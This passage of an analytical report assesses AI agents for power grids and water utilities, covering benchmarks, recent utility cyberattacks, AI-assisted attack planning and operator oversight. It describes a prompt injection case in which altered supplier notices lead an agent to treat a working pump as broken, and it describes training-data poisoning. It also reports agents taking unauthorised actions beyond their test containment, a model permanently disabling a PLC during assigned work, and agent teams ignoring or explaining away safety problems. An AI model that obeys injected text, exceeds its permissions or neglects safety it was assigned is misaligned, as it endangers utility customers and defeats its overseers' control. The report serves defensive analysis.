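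*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), one of two parts of a newer set of tests called PowerAgentBench, covers how a grid behaves in the seconds after a disturbance. In one task, agents had to repair a faulty simulation model of a solar farm by changing only four settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 each succeeded in all ten runs, and Haiku 4.5 in nine. In another task, agents had to pick out and simulate the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, then test possible remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 completed nine each, and Haiku 4.5 completed seven. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller model, completed none. Haiku and Qwen failed mainly because they could not get the simulation software to run, not because they misjudged the danger.

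The other part requires more searching. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the 20 worst double failures on a 39-bus grid. An agent could simulate only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule: check the most heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
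| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R 35B | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 1% |

Every agent had the winning rule among its tools, so GPT-5.5 could have scored 52% by checking the first 80 pairs the rule suggested. Its calculations were sound, but it chose the wrong pairs to check. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit a final answer. The test considered only overloads, not voltage. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, which may search better.

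The PowerBench results suggest that newer models still have difficulty combining evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the nine models tested, answered 74% of questions fully correctly, averaged over three types of question, but only 49% of those that compared several devices. Kimi K3 made most of its errors after it had the evidence. It retrieved more of the relevant sources for the comparison questions than any other model, and 97% of its tool calls worked, yet it answered fewer than 3% of those questions correctly.

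Repairing a grid is harder than analysing it. Rojas and colleagues built an agent on GPT-4o, now an old model, and tested it on 39 simulated grids that had limit violations after a failure. The agent fully repaired 17 of them and reduced the total number of violations by 52%.

### Learned controllers and water networks

Most of these tests concern language models, whereas the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions are better suited to learned controllers. A controller has to keep adjusting how the lines of a simulated grid connect as conditions change, so an early decision can limit later ones. This is closer to operating a grid than answering one question is. But a controller that does well may still be unable to interpret an unusual request or choose between programs.

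*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) compares methods of restoring power on a simulated 118-bus network. With 15 time steps available, two learned controllers scored 0.58 and 0.47 for restoring critical loads, while a search through possible plans scored 0.91. A system that added language-model agents scored 0.94. The study also reports a 100% "success rate" for those agents, but this only means that their output was in a valid format, so a command to close the wrong switch could count as a success.

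There is less evidence for water systems. The most economical pump controller in Wen and colleagues' simulations, described earlier, often let water pressure fall too low. Researchers usually test such controllers in EPANET, which *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) calls the standard simulator for water distribution. But EPANET's developers designed it for studying fixed scenarios, not for real-time control. *Gym4ReaL* therefore uses a fairly small network, and its developers expect larger ones to need much more computing power. Good results on a small network may not carry over to a city with thousands of miles of pipe.

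### Why average scores mislead

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time sounds reliable, but many tasks have dozens of steps. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing 50 steps without one is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, or about 60%

To complete all 50 steps 99% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.98% of the time. Catching errors along the way helps a great deal. If checks caught nine errors in ten and the agent repaired them, the error rate per step would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the agent would complete the task about 95% of the time.

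In practice, errors are often correlated. An agent that misunderstands the request at the start may carry out the next 49 steps correctly and still deliver the wrong result. If the same model then checks its work, it may repeat the mistake.

Frequent decisions create a similar problem. An agent that redispatched a grid every five minutes would make 288 decisions a day. Even if 99.9% were right, it would make a wrong one about every three and a half days. Most of these errors might be harmless, such as running a slightly more expensive generator, so a utility needs to know how bad the errors are as well as how often they happen.

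Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's scoring shows how an average can hide the worst cases. They measure each attempt at restoring power as:

Regret = (cost of the agent's outage − cost of the best plan) ÷ (cost of doing nothing − cost of the best plan)

A score of 0 means the agent matched the best known plan, and 1 means it did no better than leaving the power off. All five models had a median of 0, so each matched that plan in at least half its attempts. Their averages were also low, from 0.08 to 0.15. But in the worst 5% of attempts, even the best model scored at least 0.81 and two models scored 1, which is little or no better than leaving the power off.

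With noisy data, an idealised version of conventional restoration software averaged 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the best language model. The language models, including Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral Small 24B, are far weaker than today's best. The results are still relevant to utilities that have to run a smaller model on their own computers because they cannot send grid data to an outside company.

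Small samples can mislead too. An agent that succeeds in ten out of ten runs could still have a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Repeated runs of one scenario are also weak evidence about others. The share of dangerous pairs that GPT-5.5 found varied widely across eight versions of the same 39-bus grid, which differed only in demand and generator output.

### When the plant changes and the agent does not

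Drift, the loss of accuracy as a plant changes, can build up even when no part breaks or is replaced. Suppose a controller learned that a pump at a certain speed delivers 100 litres a second. Two years later, wear has cut this to 92. If the controller still uses the old figure and runs the pump for six hours overnight, the town's tank receives about 170 cubic metres less water than planned. Changes in demand can also cause drift, for example when a factory closes or thousands of households buy electric cars.

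Language-model agents depend less on what they learned about a particular plant, because they can look up its current state. In Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's tests, changing the network's connections, adding local generation or raising demand had no consistent effect on the models' scores. But none of the models had trained on the original networks, and the simulator's model of the changed network was always correct. If a utility rewires a substation but does not update its grid model, the solver will correctly calculate results for the old network.

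Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues also note that when an outside company updates a model it hosts, an agent using that model can act differently on an identical task. A utility should therefore repeat its offline tests regularly, not only when it changes models. To detect drift in the plant, it has to compare predictions with measurements, such as the expected and actual rise in a tank's level. It should check hot days, storms and other difficult periods separately, because a monthly average could stay steady while the agent gets worse in those conditions.

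### Teams of agents

GridMind, Grid-Agent and the outage tool at CAISO, the Californian grid operator, each divide the work among several agents. This lets each agent specialise, but an agent may assume that safety is another's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this problem in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), but on software and consulting tasks, not on infrastructure.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No program could both catch at least 95% of cases and stay within the cost target, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single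 agent's. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, so a utility cannot predict a team's behaviour from its model's capability.

Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for harm. When they did notice a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any part of it.

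The result may not apply directly to power grids, where agents often have fixed roles and a solver to check their work. Grid-Agent's third agent already looks for new problems across the whole network, which is part of what a safety lead does. But if a utility assigned pumps to one agent, electricity purchases to another and maintenance scheduling to a third, it could easily leave nobody responsible for keeping enough water in the tank to fight a fire.

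### What an absence of accidents would show

The failures above happened in simulations or on test tasks, so they harmed nobody. An outage, a contamination incident or damaged equipment traced to an AI agent would be more direct evidence of danger. Finding no such cases would only weakly suggest that agents are safe, because few have had enough authority to cause one. Trashchenkov describes work on agents for power systems as "almost entirely experimental rather than deployed".

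If twenty similar agents ran for a year without an accident, the earlier formula for testing a controller would give 95% confidence only that each causes fewer than one accident about every seven years. Showing a rate below one per century would take 300 years of combined accident-free operation, including during the storms and equipment failures when accidents are most likely.

An agent's part in an accident may also go unrecorded. Suppose an advisory agent overlooks a dangerous combination of outages, an operator follows its advice, and a line overloads on a hot afternoon. Investigators may blame the heat, the line or the operator unless the utility has kept the agent's inputs and recommendations. The utility might also prefer not to publicise a fault in a system it recently bought.

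Utilities could learn about an agent's weaknesses before it causes damage by recording why staff override it or switch it off. Managers at the French wastewater plants may sometimes have prevented a problem by switching off the AI, but a count of accidents would not include these near misses.

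## How exposed these systems are to attack, and what an agent adds

The errors in the previous section were accidental, and many would do little harm, but an attacker would try to cause the harmful ones. So far attackers have had easier ways in than through an AI agent. In July 2026 they disrupted American water systems through controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, and the official accounts describe no AI agent at any of the victims. An agent would add new weaknesses to the existing ones, and the damage an attacker could do through it depends mainly on what it has permission to change.

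### Water systems in July 2026

Utilities often fit remote equipment with a mobile modem so that staff can check a pump without driving out to it. If the modem connects a programmable logic controller (PLC) directly to the internet, strangers can reach it too. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA saw attackers "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" at water and wastewater utilities, commonly through such PLCs, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. The figure counts every system targeted, whether or not the attack succeeded, and one utility can own several of them.

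Some of the attacks succeeded. After 27 July, the FBI and the EPA, the US environmental regulator, received reports from utilities in at least seven states (FBI and EPA, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*, 2026). Intruders locked operators out of their PLCs, so staff could no longer monitor the equipment and sometimes could not control it. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. CISA (2026) also reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The harm depended partly on whether the PLC ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could take over by hand.

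CISA later confirmed that attackers had targeted water utilities in at least 12 states but said that no attack had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. In Minnesota alone, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that officials found no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe. The boil-water notices are consistent with this finding because they are a precaution.

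Iran is the main suspect, but the public evidence is circumstantial. The two official notices about the July attacks do not attribute them to anyone or mention AI. On 22 July, however, the same agencies had renewed an April warning that Iranian-affiliated attackers were exploiting PLCs in US infrastructure, according to ASIS's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

The attacks also showed how much utilities depend on their suppliers' work. CISA warned that vendors and contractors may have installed modems that aren't listed in any inventory, so even a utility with good security could be exposed. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside companies had set up several victims' networks in similar ways. An attacker who got into one network could often try the same method on the others.

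### A British generator and Polish heating plants

Much less is known about an attack in Britain the same month. The Sunday Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a power plant for four days. The British government confirmed an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said the wider system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The government has not blamed any group, and a spokesperson called the generator "tiny" by the standards of a power plant, CPO Magazine reports. Other newspapers based their stories largely on the Telegraph's, as SecurityWeek points out, so their coverage adds little evidence.

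Markus Mueller, an analyst at the security company Nozomi Networks, has "medium confidence" that the same group carried out the British and American attacks. He told Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. The incident is well established, but the details of the four-day shutdown and the Iranian link come from press reports. Nobody has published evidence that the attackers used AI.

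Poland has published far more about its own case. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit 30 wind and solar sites and a large plant that produces both heat and electricity. The same campaign stopped the steam turbine at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people, according to the *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national cyberattack response team. The operators reacted quickly and no customer lost heating. Poland later said evidence linked the hackers directly to Russia's services, Newsday reports.

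The attackers reached the smaller plant through a private mobile network set up to let any device on it communicate with any other. CERT Polska found that this setup was common in Poland and probably elsewhere. The FBI and EPA list private mobile networks as one way to protect remote equipment, so a utility that follows their advice should also check that its devices can't all reach one another.

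Damaging a plant takes more than getting into it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes the security company Kaspersky's review of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Few of the attacks reached the machinery, and the effect of those that did depended on whether the attacker understood the equipment. One attacker with that understanding destroyed the refrigeration compressors at an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Such knowledge used to be scarce, but a language model can supply some of it.

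### Where attackers have used AI

US agencies have established that attackers used AI-generated scripts in one recent campaign against Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in the United States. The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools, and energy and water were among the most targeted sectors (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, August 2026). The agencies think the attackers were probably exploring these systems and preparing to disrupt them later. They do not name a culprit or attribute any outage to the scripts.

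The July attacks on water systems did not require AI, because the attackers succeeded against poorly protected devices. Sabin's article connects those attacks to the campaign in this advisory because both involved PLCs, but that does not show that AI disrupted the water systems. The FBI had seen the July attacks only on PLCs made by Rockwell Automation.

The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time that attackers need. Experts similarly told Sabin that attackers once had to buy a device or study its manuals, and that AI shortens that work. The weaknesses attackers exploit have not changed, and the recommended defences are familiar: taking PLCs off the internet, installing updates, controlling access and watching for unusual activity. CISA repeated much of this advice in a later guide on automated AI hacking, which has affected federal agencies, local governments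 and infrastructure operators, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026).

### From a plan to a working attack

The security company Frenos tested how much AI could help an attacker who knows little about industrial equipment. It gave ten AI models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported the results of 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan.

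| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The three best | About 90% |
| The best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9–31.9% |
| The best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made 252, and gaps of more than about nine percentage points are unlikely to be luck. The models therefore differed, but the reason is unclear. Models that Frenos ranked at the frontier did worse than one that anyone can download. Some frontier models may have refused to help, for example, in which case their worse results would be little evidence of less ability. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison or check whether a particular model's safeguards worked.

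Frenos also has a commercial interest in alarming findings, since it sells simulated attacks that use AI to find weaknesses in operational technology (OT), according to CIO Influence. Even so, its figures may understate what a skilled attacker could achieve. Frenos used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that better software around the models could have improved their scores.

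A plan is only the start of an attack. The attacker still has to get in, the plan has to suit the real plant, and the attack has to do its damage before staff or protective equipment stop it. With invented odds for these steps:

Plan is sound × attacker gets in × plan suits the plant × nobody stops it = 90% × 30% × 50% × 40% ≈ 5%

If each attack has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who could automate the work and try 100 similar towns would succeed in about five of them, even though the risk to any one town might seem low. Reducing the work each attack takes may therefore matter more than raising the success rate at any one plant.

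Other tests went beyond planning. In October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen, which sells cyber defence, reported that AI models had met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory, and had moved physical equipment within minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes one case in which a model that started from a break-in at the edge of the network reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. These results are stronger evidence than plans alone that a model could carry out a real attack, but a laboratory may lack a working plant's odd mixture of old equipment and the staff who know it.

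The security company Forescout got a weaker result on a harder technical problem, using Anthropic's Claude to adapt a known attack on one PLC model to a similar model. Claude succeeded only after Forescout's researchers steered it away from several dead ends, and the final stage took more than eight hours and cost $536. Forescout accepts that its researchers might have done the job faster and more cheaply without Claude. When the team tried to extend the attack, Claude permanently disabled the PLC. The test used Claude Opus 4.6, so newer models may need less help.

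Attackers can also get better results from an existing model by giving it more computing power. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models on simulated attacks, including a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Models got further with more computing power, and the benefit showed no sign of levelling off.

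### New connections and new permissions

All of this concerns attackers' use of AI. An agent that a utility installs for its own use creates different openings for attack, starting with its connections. If the agent only gives advice, the utility can send it readings through a one-way gateway, a device that physically prevents anything from coming back. The August advisory recommends such gateways, where appropriate, for the servers that store plant data. This protection won't work for an agent that sets targets, because the agent has to send those targets back to the plant.

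The agent also needs an account with permission to act. Anyone who takes over the account can do whatever the agent could do, and the commands will look normal because they come from an authorised source. The risk depends on how much access the utility allows the account. An attacker gains little if the account can only change one number within a fixed range, but could rewrite the control logic if a contractor gave it full engineering rights to save time during installation.

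Even an agent with no authority over equipment can be worth attacking. Staff may have given it wiring diagrams, operating procedures and a list of the plant's weak points so that it can answer their questions. An intruder who can question the agent can learn how the machinery works, knowledge that most attackers in Kaspersky's review lacked.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material that a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, trace the problem to a failure to separate instructions from data. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it has to read as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to follow.

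Suppose an agent reads suppliers' notices to find out when a pump will be out of service. An attacker could alter a notice to include an instruction to treat a working pump as broken. A person would find this odd and call the supplier, but the agent might plan without that pump. The attacker would not need a password or a connection to the control network, because the utility itself gives the notice to the agent.

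Conventional software is much less exposed to prompt injection. A program that takes an electricity price as input will reject a sentence or fail to read it. Learned controllers that take in only numbers, such as the AI at the French wastewater plants, can't follow a written instruction either. Prompt injection is therefore a reason to be careful with language models in particular, and to use a program that reads no outside text to choose pump settings.

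Splitting the work among several agents does not necessarily make the system safer. If one agent reads emails and another schedules pumps, the first may include a false instruction in its summary, and the second may follow it because it came from another agent. Xu and colleagues find that research on these interactions is much less mature than research on protecting a single language model. Filters can catch some malicious text, but a utility should assume that some will get through and limit what the agent can do when that happens.

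### False data

An attacker can also mislead an AI system without giving it instructions, for example by corrupting the data it learns from. If someone altered a year of pump data so that low pressure appeared harmless on hot days, a controller trained on that data might let the pressure fall in the next heatwave. Ordinary tests could miss the fault because the controller would behave well in all other conditions.

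The other way is to falsify the readings the system receives while it runs. Attackers already deceive people this way. The security site infosecge describes attacks on US infrastructure in which intruders altered the data on operators' screens. *Cyber Brief (August 2026)*, from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, describes a group with apparent links to China that manipulated network records to hide its activity.

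Human operators can sometimes catch false readings in ways an agent may not be able to. They can hear that a pump has stopped, send someone to look at the tank, or take a call from a customer who has no water. An agent usually has only the data its designers connected it to. It might spot an inconsistency sooner by comparing more readings than a person could, but only if the attacker has left some of those readings unaltered.

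### Suppliers, and one flaw at many sites

A utility may rely on one company for its agent, another for the underlying model and a third for the servers, and an attacker could get in through any of them. SANS, the training organisation, now counts suppliers among the main routes into OT, because breaking into one can give an attacker leverage over dozens of plants. Attackers also target the software used to build AI systems. CERT-EU reports that in August 2026 attackers were exploiting a flaw in one such platform to steal credentials for cloud services.

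Cloud services also fail without an attack, as the lost connections at the French wastewater plants showed. A utility can tolerate such failures if it has kept its old controls in working order.

Shared suppliers can also make simultaneous break-ins more likely. If each of 50 utilities has an independent 1% chance a year of a break-in through its agent, the chance of five or more break-ins in the same year is about one in 7,000. If all 50 use the same supplier, and an attacker has a 1% chance a year of getting into all of them through it, the average is still half a break-in a year, but the chance of 50 at once is one in 100. Neighbouring utilities could then no longer lend one another staff and equipment, because all of them would need help.

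A good supplier might still be the safer choice for a small town with no security staff. If the supplier reduced the yearly chance of a break-in to 0.1%, the average number of break-ins would fall by 90%. The chance of 50 at once would then be one in 1,000, still higher than the chance of even five independent break-ins. Each town gains from this arrangement but has little reason to consider the risk of widespread failure it creates for the region.

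On a power grid, the total power under one supplier's control matters more than its number of customers. Under the N-1 rule, grid operators prepare to lose the largest single component, but not for thousands of batteries to change their output together. Operators could cap the total battery power that any one supplier's agents control at the largest loss the grid is already prepared for. The cap should count each battery's full swing from charging to discharging, which is twice its rated power.

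### Agents that exceed their permission

Agents can also cause a security incident without an outside attacker. In July 2026, agents running mainly on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 19 instances during the AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, according to CERT-EU. Their targets included real people who had nothing to do with the tests, though the institute reported no harm. In a separate test, a Meta model broke into another organisation's systems after a tester made a configuration error.

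These agents had been told to hack something, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a pump-scheduling agent would do. The containment failures are more relevant, because specialists had set up the tests and the agents still reached systems outside them. A water utility that relies on written instructions to contain an agent is unlikely to do better, so it needs network equipment that blocks every connection the agent does not require.

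Forescout worries less about an agent deciding to attack a controller than about an authorized agent taking a wrong action. Its disabled PLC is a good example, because Claude destroyed the device while doing work the researchers had asked for.

### The town's pumps under attack

The invented town from the section on gradual adoption shows which of these weaknesses could affect the equipment. In the last stage of the town's plan, the agent may set the tank level at which the PLC starts the pump, normally 60%, anywhere from 55% to 75%. The pump still stops at 90%, and the tank must stay above 50%.

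| Weakness | If the agent advises | If the agent sets targets | Could it defeat the PLC's limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the plant | Data may leak, but a one-way gateway leaves no route back | An attacker may use the agent's route in | Yes, if the route also reaches the PLC's program |
| Stolen account | The attacker can read plans and alter advice | The attacker can move the start mark within its range | Only if the account has wider permissions |
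| Prompt injection | A bad schedule, which the operator may reject | Bad start marks within the range | Not while the PLC enforces the range |
| False data | A bad schedule | Bad start marks within the range | Yes: a false tank level misleads the PLC too, even without an agent |
| Supplier or cloud service | A bad schedule, or none | Bad start marks, or a return to 60% and 90% if data stop | Only if the supplier can also reach the PLC |
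| Same flaw in many towns | Many bad schedules on one day | Many tanks run low together | No, since each PLC still limits its own pump |

An attacker who fully controlled the agent could hold the start mark at 55%, so the tank would fall five percentage points lower than usual before the pump started. It would stay above 50% as long as the pump could keep up with demand. The attacker could not switch the pump on and off rapidly, because the PLC runs it until the tank reaches 90%. The town would still have water, but with less in reserve and a higher electricity bill.

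This protection works only if the PLC itself rejects any start mark outside the range and the agent's account cannot change the PLC's program. If the range exists only in the agent's instructions, a malicious sentence in a document might override it.

An agent that only gives advice can do more harm than one with direct control. If an operator enters a bad schedule from the agent without noticing the problem, and the PLC carries it out without checking it, the tank could drain below 50%. An agent that could only move the start mark within its range would do less harm. The town should apply the same limits to schedules that people enter.

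### Do weak passwords matter more than agents?

Supporters of agents can argue that attention to new weaknesses is misplaced because existing ones do the damage. Recent attacks support this argument. Intruders in the United States used exposed PLCs, and those in Poland used a badly configured network. After the April warning about Iranian-affiliated attackers, a scan found 5,219 internet-exposed PLCs from the Rockwell group, nearly 3,900 of them in the United States, according to infosecge.

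This argument is convincing as advice on what to do first. A town that doesn't know which modems it owns should find and disconnect them before spending money on an agent or its defense. Disconnecting a PLC from the internet costs little and removes a weakness that attackers are using now. Even so, many small utilities have trouble paying for basic security.

The argument is much weaker as a reason to stop worrying about agents. Few agents have any authority over water or power equipment, so attackers have had little reason to target them, and the record of past attacks doesn't show whether agents are secure. Fixing passwords also would not stop prompt injection, because the malicious text arrives through a channel the utility opened on purpose.

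The two problems also make each other worse. Security agencies are telling utilities to remove connections to their control equipment, while software companies are telling them to add some. The contractor who installed an undocumented modem might also install the agent. A utility that has lost track of a few modems is unlikely to keep track of an agent's accounts, data sources and software updates, so its record on ordinary security is a fair test of whether it is ready for an agent.

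### Do defenders need AI because attackers have it?

Speed is the best reason to use AI in defence. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* cites research by the security company ReliaQuest in which intruders took 34 minutes to spread from the first computer to others, and four minutes in the fastest case. A security analyst who has to read an alert, investigate it and get approval to act could easily take longer. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, quotes Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, as saying that the barrier for attackers "used to be expertise" and is now time.

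Defenders do not always have to act faster than attackers, however. The PLCs that attackers reached in July were already open to the internet, and their owners could have disconnected them at any time without AI. AI could still have helped to find them. The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test of whether AI models could find insecure settings in the institute's own cloud systems. A small utility with no security staff might benefit even more from such a search.

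Attackers' use of AI is a reason to have AI monitor networks, but not to let it control the water supply. A monitoring system looks for signs of an intruder in network traffic, and it doesn't need permission to start a pump or choose a chlorine dose. It can also detect sabotage by comparing pump and tank readings with expected values. Supporters of agents might argue that an agent running the pumps could notice sabotage because it would have a model of how the plant should behave, but a monitoring system can use the same kind of model without controlling the equipment.

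AI that monitors networks can also do harm if it is allowed to isolate devices. Booz Allen, which has a commercial interest in the result, reports that automated decoys and prepared responses reduced attackers' coverage by more than 95% in controlled tests. Those responses included isolating devices, which is usually a minor nuisance in an office. But if a system at a waterworks mistook an engineer for an intruder and isolated a PLC, operators would be unable to see or control their equipment, as happened in the July attack.

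Searching for weaknesses carries a similar risk, because some industrial equipment fails when it receives unexpected traffic. A defensive AI should therefore monitor the control network without sending traffic to it, and test for weaknesses on spare equipment. It may also need protection from prompt injection, since the emails and log files it reads can contain text that an attacker wrote.

Forescout advises organisations to decide before an attack which responses they will leave to AI, within what limits, and how they will reverse a mistake. The town could sensibly let the AI disconnect an office laptop immediately, or block a new connection from the internet to the control network. The AI would need an operator's approval to cut off a pump's PLC, unless staff had already practised running that pump by hand.

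## Whether operators can supervise an agent and take over from it

Nearly every proposal for using AI agents in infrastructure relies on a person to catch the agent's mistakes. That person may approve each plan, watch the agent work or take control when it fails. Approval can work well if operators have time to check a plan and know the plant well enough to have made one themselves. Watching is much less dependable, because people cannot concentrate for hours on a machine that rarely goes wrong. Operators can take over only if they have practiced recently and the plant changes slowly enough for them to catch up.

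### Approving, watching and taking over

| Task | Time | Information | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | A few minutes, before the plan is out of date | The plan, the data behind it, its simulated effects and the alternatives | Judging whether the plan suits the real plant, including facts missing from the model |
| Watching the agent | Constant attention for a whole shift | What the agent is doing, independent readings, and whether the monitoring tools work | Knowing what normal operation looks like |
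| Taking over | Enough to notice, understand and act before a limit is crossed | The plant's current state and what the agent has already changed | Running the equipment by hand, often in unusual conditions |

The software needn't make approval slow. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, a 2023 paper, describes a grid assistant that ranks possible actions in under three seconds. The operator tries them in a simulation and chooses one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, an advisory tool that offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. Checking a plan is often easier than finding one, since a single simulation can show whether it would overload a line. But the operator has to know if a repair crew is working on a line that the model shows as available,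 because the simulation won't reveal it.

Taking over is possible only if:

Time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until a limit is crossed

Suppose the pump in the invented town fails to start when the tank falls to 60%, and the level drops by four percentage points an hour. Staff have two and a half hours before the tank reaches its 50% minimum. If they need 10 minutes to notice, 30 to understand the problem and 45 to reach the pump and start it by hand, they finish with more than an hour to spare. If the first alarm sounds at 52%, they have only half an hour and will be too late.

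### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) explains why better automation can make it harder for operators to take over. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people, including handling unusual failures. Handling these failures takes more skill than routine operation, but operators no longer get the routine practice that would have built that skill.

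Operators lose manual skill without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, but someone out of practice overcorrects and makes the process swing back and forth. The operator then cannot tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings. Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned the same skills.

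Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from an agent in an emergency may not have that long. At the time of the 2003 North American blackout, grid operators had 30 minutes to prepare the system for its next possible failure, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). An operator who spent half an hour catching up would have had no time left to make those preparations.

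Operators cannot reliably keep this picture by watching the agent closely. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could stay attentive for no more than about half an hour when watching a display where little happened. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* also reports that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. An agent might keep a tank full by running a worn pump for longer each night, so that staff discover the wear only when the pump can no longer keep up.

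Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

She was writing about industrial automation that could not discuss its decisions. A language-model agent can answer questions in plain English, which might help an operator catch up faster. But its answers can be wrong, as when an agent in the tests described earlier reported a voltage from the wrong part of the grid.

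### How readily people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

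With the alarm assistant that Kroposki presents, the operator answers yes or no to a proposed solution. Either answer takes one keystroke, but after a "no" the operator still has to find another solution. A tool that offers several tested plans makes it easier to reject a bad one.

Labelling data is very different from running a grid, and experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who knew nothing about the task and had no stake in it. In studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own field, evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found less automation bias in a sample from the US Military Academy than among the general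 public, and suggests that training can reduce the bias.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which experts as well as novices monitored automation too little. In one study it cites, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

A better agent may therefore have a worse supervisor:

Bad plans carried out = number of plans × share that are bad × share of bad plans that operators miss

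Suppose an agent makes 10,000 plans, 1% of them bad, and operators miss a tenth of the bad ones, so ten bad plans are carried out. A newer agent makes only a tenth as many bad plans, but operators have come to trust it and miss half of them, so five are carried out. The newer agent is still safer, but it has only halved the number of bad plans carried out. A utility that assumed its operators would stay as alert as before would have expected a 90% reduction, from ten to one.

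*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* distinguishes misuse (accepting incorrect advice) from disuse (rejecting correct advice). Teaching operators to distrust the agent is not a solution because it can lead to disuse, and an operator who rejects a sound plan during a storm may prolong an outage. Utilities should therefore measure both errors.

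### Help when operators are overloaded

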